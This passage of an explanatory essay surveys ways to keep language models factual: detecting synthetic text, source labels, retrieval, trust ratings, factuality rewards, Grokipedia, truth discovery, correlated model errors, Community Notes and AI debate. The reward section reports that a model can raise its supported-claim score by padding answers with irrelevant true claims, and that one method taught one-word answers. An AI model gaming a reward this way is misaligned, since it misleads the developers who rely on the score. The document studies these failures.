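- how quickly rare phrases thin out
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is

Machine-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary, fewer rare phrases and less disagreement between the models. The method compares the batch with a sample of text known to predate generative AI. If *f* is the list of measurements for the batch, *μ* the averages for the older text and *Σ* a matrix describing how the measurements vary together in that text, the score is

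*s* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)).

If the measurements were uncorrelated and the batch was 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, the score would be √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. When two measurements tend to move together, the matrix keeps the same difference from being counted twice.

Some human writing is naturally repetitive, so a simple threshold for flagging a batch can raise too many false alarms. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, a simple threshold flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopaedic samples. A threshold based on a separate set of clean documents brought the rate to between 4% and 7% for every type of text. Most of these samples were imitations built from templates, so real contracts and medical notes could give different results.

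There is still very little evidence that the method helps. In the main ranking test, the "machine-written" text was a set of repetitive sentences that the researchers wrote themselves. The score did well at ranking batches by their share of this text (correlation 0.93), but the vocabulary measurement alone did slightly better (0.97). Myakala and colleagues expect the other two measurements to matter more for fluent AI text, which keeps a wide vocabulary.

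Another experiment tested whether removing suspicious text helps a small model learn eight invented facts. The model learned at least seven of them even when 70% of its training text was contaminated, so there was no damage to repair. Removing 75% of the text deleted some documents that stated the facts, and the model then recalled only five or six.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would leave human falsehoods in place and throw out accurate machine-written pages. SynthSentry also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it, so it offers little protection against a deliberate campaign.

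### Attaching the source to the text

A developer can keep doubtful text and tell the model where each document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's name, such as "en.wikipedia.org", at the top of every document for the first 90% of training. The model learned to predict only the text after the name. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them.

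A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion fragments of text, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. Ordinary training gave 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion fragments to reach 56.7%. The saving in data is large, but the gain in accuracy is one percentage point, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

Users can also steer the model by starting a prompt with a website's address. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Addresses the researchers had invented, such as "factquizmaster.com", also raised the average score, so a propaganda site might benefit from a trustworthy-sounding name.

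The names seem to improve training regardless of what they mean. Gao and colleagues replaced them with meaningless codes and concluded that they mainly serve to group documents from the same source. Later papers broadly agree that the level of detail matters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full addresses sped up training but broad quality scores and topic labels did not. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), finer quality scores do help, but add nothing when the model already has the addresses.

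Source labels can also hurt a model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that models trained with labels were worse at working out the context from a short passage. This could matter in practice because users' questions are often short and have no label.

Labels may be most useful when the correct answer varies by place. The school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model trained on both countries' text may give everyone the American answer. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. They then asked each question once for each of two countries and measured how often the model's probabilities shifted towards the right answer for both.

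| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Both kinds of model received the country's name with the question, so the difference comes from training. That difference is much smaller than the one between the two model sizes.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not test disputed facts, where adapting answers to the reader's country could be undesirable. A model that did this might place Crimea in Russia for Russians and in Ukraine for Ukrainians. It would keep the competing claims separate, but each reader would see only their own government's position.

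A developer who finds a false answer may also want to trace it to its source. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to add a code identifying the dataset behind its answer when a developer switches on a debugging mode. The model predicts this code, so the code can be wrong. *DataDignity* (2026) used 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles to test how well other methods could identify the document behind an answer. The methods did much worse when questions were indirect or disguised, so tests with plainly worded questions overstated how well they worked.

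Publishers could provide a more reliable record by adding cryptographic signatures to their pages, which would let anyone check who published a file and whether it has changed since. Content Credentials, an industry standard used mainly for images and video, works this way. Signatures would help a developer reject a forged Reuters article, but a state broadcaster can sign its own scripts. Anyone who copies the text to another site can also leave the signature behind.

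### Looking the answer up

Retrieval changes the model's input but does not change its parameters. A model trained before November 2026 can report the proof of the Riemann hypothesis if a search finds a page about it. With search turned off, its answer will again be that the problem is unsolved.

This makes retrieval the quickest way to correct an answer, since an editor can fix a page in minutes. But it only works if the model runs a search. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that most of ChatGPT's answers to logged-out free users involved no search.

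The November 2025 study by DeVerna and colleagues compared the main options on PolitiFact's claims. Standard models had scored only 0.1 to 0.3 on F1 when working from memory, and other set-ups changed the score as follows:

| Set-up | Change in F1 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | From −0.03 to small gains | A standard model |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | +0.35 | The same model without search |
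| GPT-4o with web search | +0.50 | The same model without search |
| Gemini models with web search | A decline | The same models without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact's articles | +0.26 to +0.66 | The same standard models without summaries |
| Both search and summaries, GPT-4o mini | +0.24 | Search alone |
| Both search and summaries, GPT-4o | +0.16 | Search alone |

Reasoning helped little, presumably because thinking for longer doesn't supply a missing fact. Search helped only when it found something useful. The Gemini models almost never cited a page, while the GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in about 45% of their answers. The curated system was more dependable because it had a smaller collection to search. For 96% of claims, the right summary was among its first three results.

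These scores measure agreement with PolitiFact, which supplied both the summaries and the labels, so a model that repeated PolitiFact's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. A harder test would give models one fact-checker's articles and score their answers against another's labels. Most of the claims in the study were older than the models, so a harder test would also need claims that are only hours old and have not yet been fact-checked.

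### Should a source's rating change the verdict?

A retrieval system can attach a rating to each document, such as "high trust" or "low trust". In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue that these ratings should affect a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, but that the verdict should depend on what the documents say. They tested this by swapping the high and low ratings without changing the documents.

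The models' confidence moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from the Qwen3 models, and up to 50% from Veri-R1, a model trained for fact-checking. Most changes in the Qwen verdicts were to or from "not enough information". That is a defensible response when every source is unreliable, and Su and colleagues accept that other developers might want it. Reversals between "supported" and "refuted" are harder to justify, and they made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test.

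Training can strengthen this dependence. After Su and colleagues rewarded the larger Qwen model for correct verdicts, the share of verdicts that changed in the main test rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, although the reward was not based on ratings. This may be because every training claim with a low-trust source happened to be false. Training on both versions of each claim, with the same correct verdict, reduced the dependence in the smaller model but had no detectable effect in the larger one.

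Someone who controls the ratings may therefore be able to influence the answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source and varied only the accuracy that the prompt claimed for the source. Gemma adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the claimed accuracy was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 7.4% and 9.6%. Following a source that really is 90% accurate can be sensible, so Gemma's behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, but the models had no way to check the claimed accuracy.

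### Rewarding answers that documents support

Developers can also use reference documents during post-training, so that the model learns to give supported answers without searching each time. *EvidenceRL* (2026) traces the idea to WebGPT and GopherCite, two systems from 2021 and 2022 that learned to cite evidence. The usual method now splits an answer into individual claims, retrieves documents about each one and has a language model check whether they support it. The reward depends on the share of claims that are supported.

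One reason to check every claim is that a model can reach a correct answer through invented steps. *FARCA* (2026) points out that rewarding only the final answer would reinforce those steps too.

A model can raise its share of supported claims by padding its answer. If 18 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, it scores 90%. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 38 out of 40, or 95%, but the two errors remain. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that claim-by-claim checks are also too slow to calculate rewards during training, and proposes a faster version that includes a score for relevance.

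*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if none of the retrieved documents contradicts the answer and 0 otherwise. The model therefore can't make up for an error by padding its answer. In long answers from Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. The model also learned to answer "I don't know" more often, and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on one test of obscure facts. Its score for general answer quality fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a claim-by-claim reward.

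A later study gives reason for caution about such results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, but could not fully reproduce any of them. When they applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, none improved substantially on the unmodified model. Two of the methods lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, by about 18 and 25 percentage points.

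The rewards often favoured something other than accuracy. A method called FAITH taught the model to give one-word answers. On biographies, it had the highest share of supported claims of any method, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per person, compared with 12 for the untrained model.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, and often for less time than its developers had, so they may have underestimated some methods. They gave the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* about a tenth of its original training. They did not include the all-or-nothing reward, so the result for that reward still needs an independent test.

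The choice of reference affected scores more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the methods changed. Where two human reviewers agreed, the checker was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If such a checker were used as a reward, it would often penalise true claims that it couldn't confirm. That could teach a model to leave out obscure facts, which are also the ones most at risk from training on synthetic data.

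The all-or-nothing reward has the same weakness as ConflictScore. An answer that describes a dispute can earn the full reward, but a plain answer to a settled question earns nothing if one unreliable page in the collection contradicts it.

### Wikipedia, Grokipedia and the plan to rewrite the corpus

Wikipedia is the closest thing to a shared reference for language models. It appears in training data, answer keys and factuality checks. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a ranking by the marketing software company Ahrefs, lists it second after Reddit.

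Wikipedia's volunteer editors have tried to keep machine-written text out. In August 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs of unchecked AI writing, such as invented references. In March 2026, it banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for basic copy-editing and translation. Editors still have to recognise machine-written text to enforce the ban.

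Elon Musk's company xAI took the opposite approach in October 2025, when it launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that its model Grok writes. According to Techdirt, it started from copies of Wikipedia's content, which Grok then expanded. In August 2026, Techdirt quoted a Lawfare investigation that found the site had stopped processing suggested edits in April without telling anyone. Its page on SpaceX did not mention the company's stock market launch in June. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported on 30 September that Grok had begun rechecking articles and processing suggestions again.

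In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, journalist Bill Adair (2026) criticizes the site's errors but credits it with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. That combination is awkward for a reference because obscure details are the hardest to check elsewhere.

Chatbots cite Grokipedia far less than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gives Ahrefs' counts as 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia, a ratio of about 1 to 70. Grokipedia's influence could still be larger on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover. If Grok invents a detail in a Grokipedia article and another company's chatbot cites it, a user who consults both could mistake one error for two independent confirmations.

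In June 2025, Musk said that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. Grokipedia is a visible step toward this, but xAI does not appear to have disclosed how much of its training corpus it has rewritten.

Rephrased web pages can be good training data, so it's reasonable to consider having a model correct the errors in a training set. The difficulty is deciding what counts as an error. Suppose 5% of 10,000 statements are wrong, and the model flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 400 wrong statements and 475 right ones. Deleting them all would reduce the error rate to about 1%, but would also remove 475 true statements, probably including many unusual ones. If the model instead corrected the 400 and replaced the 475 with falsehoods, the error rate would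 rise to 5.75%. On political questions, the mistakes would also tend to follow the model's leanings, and a developer who discarded the original text would have no way to find them.

### When an official page changes

Official sources can change for political reasons too. Until November 2025, the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The agency then revised the page to say that this "is not an evidence-based claim", because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change.

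The revision was not based on new evidence of a link. Large studies have repeatedly found none, including a Danish one that followed more than 650,000 children and compared those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with those who had not. No study can rule out every possible effect, so almost no claim that something is harmless would count as evidence-based under the page's new standard.

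Every method in this section could carry the CDC's revised text on vaccines and autism into a model. Because the page is on a government domain, blocklists would let it through and rating services would probably trust it. A source label would still read "cdc.gov". A retrieval system might place the page first, and an all-or-nothing reward could penalise a model for stating plainly that vaccines do not cause autism. Southern reports that government health sites have risen in ChatGPT's US citation rankings, which makes such revisions more consequential. But models have also learned from many older pages and medical papers, so they may well contradict the new text, especially when they answer without a search.

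A label for disagreement would not solve this problem. *From Verdict to Process* (2026) trains a fact-checking system on AVeriTeC, a dataset whose labels include "Supported", "Refuted", "Not Enough Evidence" and "Conflicting Evidence". The last label would suit a question on which good studies disagree. Applying it to vaccines and autism because one agency changed its page would treat a dispute between authorities as conflicting evidence.

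Developers can make such changes easier to notice by keeping dated copies of the reference pages they use. A program could then alert a reviewer when a page's conclusion reverses, and the reviewer could check whether the new version cites new research and whether health agencies in other countries have made the same change.

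## How can reliability be estimated when no reference is agreed?

When people can't agree on a reference, developers can still estimate how reliable sources are by comparing their claims. The standard method rates a source as more reliable when other sources tend to confirm its claims, but it fails when sources copy one another or share false beliefs, as language models often do. Other methods look for answers that are more popular than people expect, notes that opposing camps both find helpful, or the side that wins a debate. These methods measure different things, and people can agree on a false claim or be persuaded of one. Some questions eventually get a clear answer, which developers can use as a label without anyone voting, but many political disputes are never settled.

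### Estimating truth and reliability together

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes a family of methods that resolve conflicts between sources by estimating how reliable each source is. The problem looks circular, because judging a source requires knowing which claims are true, which in turn depends on which sources are reliable. The methods start with a guess about each source's reliability, use it to estimate which claims are true, use those estimates to improve the guess, and repeat.

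Suppose three websites, A, B and C, each answer six yes-or-no questions about local history, and nobody has an answer key. We start by assuming that each site is right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Each site's answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If all three agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If two agree and the third disagrees, the odds that the two are right are 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1, or 80%.

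A site's new accuracy estimate is the average chance that its answers are right. For A, that is (98% + 4 × 80% + 20%)/6 = 73%. For B and C, it is 63% each. We then repeat the calculation with these figures in place of 80%:

| Question | Sites that agree with A | Chance A is right, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | 98% | 89% | 81% |
| 2 and 3 | B only | 80% | 73% | 72% |
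| 4 and 5 | C only | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| 6 | Neither | 20% | 48% | 59% |

By the third round, the method gives A's answer to question 6 more weight than the answer shared by the other two sites, because B and C have disagreed with each other so often that their agreement here adds little support. Six questions are far too few to justify that conclusion, but the same arithmetic works with millions.

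### From patient records to the web

The idea goes back to medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often observers made mistakes when compiling patient records, without knowing the patients' true responses. Their model gives each observer separate error rates for each true answer, so it can distinguish a doctor who misses illnesses from one who sees illnesses that aren't there. The EM algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates.

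Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied a similar loop to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts from web pages, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They then estimated the accuracy of 119 million pages, starting from an assumed 80%.

Much of the difficulty came from the extraction programs. In one example, four pages gave Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan, and two didn't mention it. Five error-prone programs read the eight pages and produced 12 extractions for each country. Simply counting the extractions would have produced a tie, so the researchers estimated the programs' errors separately from the pages' errors.

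The resulting trust scores differed greatly from popularity. The researchers manually checked 100 websites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of a site's popularity based on links from other pages. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

Even this system worked much better with a reference. When Dong and colleagues set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of assuming 80%, the squared error of their truth estimates fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the labels for that test, which may have exaggerated the gain. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) notes that public datasets with complete ground truth are hard to obtain, which makes such overlaps hard to avoid.

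Truth discovery estimates which claims are true by assuming that a source's record on other claims is a good guide to the claim in question. A propagandist can exploit this by publishing accurate sports results and weather reports for years and lying only about a war. Scoring each source's reliability separately by subject would help, but each score would then be based on less evidence.

### Why nine copies count as one

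The arithmetic above also assumes that the sources make their mistakes independently. If three independent sources are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If each source is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 90% of the time. If the nine are copies of one source, they all make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

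Copying does more harm in truth discovery than in a simple vote, because it also inflates the copied source's reliability score. Suppose C in the example had copied all of B's answers. A would then agree with both sites on three questions and contradict both on the other three. After one round, the estimated accuracy would be 89% for B and C and 59% for A. Anyone who controls two sites can deliberately inflate their scores this way.

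Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava addressed this problem in *Integrating Conflicting Data* by accounting for dependence between sources. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of dependence than shared truths, since two careful sources will often agree because they are both right, but they are unlikely to invent the same wrong date. *Knowledge-Based Trust* left out copy detection because nobody had made it work for billions of web sources.

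Machine-written text makes copying harder to detect. Suppose nine publishers ask the same chatbot for an article about a village's bridge. The chatbot gives the same wrong century for its construction each time but words each article differently. A program that looks for duplicated sentences would treat the articles as nine separate sources, and none of the publishers would have copied from another, yet the date came from one chatbot. Two different chatbots could also have learned the error from the same page.

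Partial dependence also reduces the value of adding voters. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if voters' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten independent ones. If shared influences never make the average voter more likely to be wrong than right, the majority still converges on the right answer, though more slowly. But if everyone has learned the same false story, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

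### Different models, same mistakes

Kohli's nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, and other AI models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong options.

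Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, and also when they were more accurate, even across companies. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so shared training data need not explain all of this agreement. Whatever causes them, shared errors make vote counts less reliable.

Kim and colleagues also used models' answers in place of an answer key. Each LLM judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

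A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek predict share prices and found that the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

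Truth discovery doesn't correct errors that sources share. A source that holds the group's false belief looks reliable because the others confirm it. Kohli tried several methods on the nine judges, including Dawid and Skene's, with little benefit.

A common precaution is to choose models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim with probability

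*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%, but lowering each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In the researchers' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1, but had a small and inconsistent effect on shared errors. The researchers used two kinds of probe to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other.

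Researchers can find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. This check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' ordinary answers. It can't reveal a false belief that both models hold consistently, the kind that a propaganda campaign or a common misconception would produce.

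*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus among different models can still be a good guide on reasoning problems when their wrong answers are scattered, as in the example of the battle with 14 wrong dates. But it also identifies a minimum error rate that no measure of agreement can detect, because sometimes every model gives the same wrong answer.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A majority can also be wrong because few people have the relevant knowledge. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is the state's best-known city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the people who know this usually also know that most others don't.

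Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 90% would say yes if it were. People who know both figures, but not which situation they are in, will predict something in between, such as 75%. The actual 60% is lower than they predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

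Across 490 questions about subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so provided little useful information.

Predicting future events is harder because nobody yet knows the answer. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, found small gains, mainly among knowledgeable people:

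| Events predicted | Respondents | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| American football games | All | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| American football games | High scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 2018 US elections | All | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 2018 US elections | High scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball games | Mostly well-informed fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

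The gain of 3.1 points among the political experts amounts to three or four races out of 110. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat the crowd in all three studies.

The rule estimates the best answer given what the respondents collectively know. Prelec and colleagues proved that it works for ideal respondents, who know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. On politically divided questions, people may misjudge how many others share a belief. Suppose 20% of respondents think the moon landings were faked and predict that 25% will agree, while the other 80% predict 5%. The average prediction is 9%, so "faked" is more popular than expected and the rule selects it.

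People can also manipulate it by lying about their predictions. Suppose 40% support an answer, and honest predictions of its support average 45% among both supporters and non-supporters. The answer would lose because its support is lower than predicted. If its supporters all predicted 0% instead, the average prediction would drop to 27%, and the answer would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this, but members of a campaign could still lie if they cared more about the result than the reward.

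### Community Notes and agreement across camps

Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The system publishes a note only if its ratings pass a test that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

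*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generously this user rates. *f*ᵤ is the user's viewpoint, and *f*ₙ is the viewpoint the note appeals to. The program infers both viewpoints from past ratings rather than from users' stated politics. The last term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and it typically has to exceed 0.40 for the note to appear.

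Suppose *μ* is 0.3, all users are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +0.5 or −0.5. If both camps rate a note 1, the equation fits with *i*ₙ = 0.7 and *f*ₙ = 0, and the note passes. If one camp rates it 1 and the other rates it 0, the equation fits with *i*ₙ = 0.2 and *f*ₙ = 1, and the note fails. It would still fail if 90 of its 100 raters came from the approving camp, although it would score 90% in a simple vote.

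The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this is equivalent to starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note that would eventually settle at 0.7 therefore needs about 12 ratings to reach the threshold of 0.40, and one that would settle at 0.5 needs about 36. Of about 530,000 notes that met all the main requirements except this threshold, a third would pass if they received more ratings of the same quality.

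The formula estimates agreement across camps, not truth, but some evidence suggests that the notes it selects inform readers. In the survey experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a selected note were less likely to agree with the misleading claim. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites several studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking was about as accurate as experts' work. It also reports that contributors often rely on professional fact-checkers, so the crowd is not a fully independent check on them.

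But most notes never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the system rated 7.9% of all notes helpful and 4.0% not helpful, while the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. *Fact-check?* studied posts that users had asked Grok to check, and found notes on 7.0% of those Grok rated inaccurate and 1.6% of those it rated accurate. The absence of a note is therefore very weak evidence that a post is true.

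Notes also arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that a post has typically reached 80% of its audience by about that time. The delay matters less to developers who want training labels than to readers, but the small number of published notes would limit their usefulness to both.

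AI has made notes easier to write, but not easier to get rated. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with an 86% increase in helpful notes shown. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that, over roughly the past year, submissions rose by 59% from one half-year to the next while ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings hardly changed. Humans still do the rating, so a mistake shared by several models can't be published without human raters' approval.

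*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test in which 13.1% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human-written notes. But only 1.1% of the AI notes were rated unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of the human notes. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, so the comparison doesn't show which were better written.

Coordinated raters can exploit the system by faking agreement. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, estimated that such a group could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. X has since introduced countermeasures.

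The formula can also fail when everyone is honest. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X represents each rater's viewpoint with a single number, so the system can miss other divisions. Suppose most raters of a note about South Georgia are Argentine, and Argentina's left and right both claim the island. The note would appear to have agreement between opponents, although British raters would reject it. Conversely, an accurate note on vaccines and autism could fail because one camp rejects it.

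### Debate before judges with opposed beliefs

A developer can try to improve opinions before asking for a label, instead of counting existing ones. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an opponent can point out its weaknesses.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims before and after three rounds of discussion. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less effectively than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and in others a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

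| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clear for mainstream judges, but for sceptics the difference in final accuracy was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2).

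In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. Debate looks better by comparison partly because of the design, since judges in a debate always heard the case for the truth, while those with one adviser heard it only about half the time. Comparing debate with a single adviser who fairly presented both sides would have been a harder test of debate.

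Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants. These judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without such profiles. They would be much cheaper than human judges, but they could make some of the same errors as the debaters.

Debate directly measures which side the judge finds more persuasive. The result is evidence of truth only if true claims are easier to defend, and a debater with better rhetoric or invented evidence can win with a false claim. In this study, both debaters had reference documents, and the correct answers came from experts who had checked the claims against scientific papers. On a question with no agreed documents, the judge would have less evidence to judge by. Two copies of one model could also share a false premise that neither would challenge.

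### Outcomes that settle the question

Events eventually settle some questions, so developers don't need a vote to label them. If a model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass by June, anyone can check in July whether it passed. The developer can reward a low Brier score, as in the benchmarks for disputed questions, but with the actual outcome (1 or 0) as the target. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a forecast of 100% has an expected score of 0.30. The reward therefore encourages the model to report its actual uncertainty, whereas rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer pushes it towards certainty.

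In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The model matched or beat the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, and its probabilities were better calibrated: events it rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), gave Qwen3-32B only information from before each event. Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, and the trained model outperformed a Qwen model seven times its size.

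These studies used past events. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead has models forecast future events, stores their reasoning, and updates the models when the results arrive. Three open models improved over successive days of training. This method is slow because it has to wait for results, but it guarantees that the answers were not in the training data.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about prediction-market questions that had already been settled. Leading commercial models seemed 35.8% better than small ones, but the gap shrank to 8.9% on questions settled after all the models' training data ended. Much of the leading models' apparent forecasting ability may have been recall of outcomes in their training data.

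Douven also used resolved questions to learn how much weight to give each model when combining their forecasts. The weighted forecasts were better than those of any single model or a simple average. Unlike truth discovery, this method didn't have to infer reliability from agreement. The weights may not carry over to subjects where outcomes are never known.

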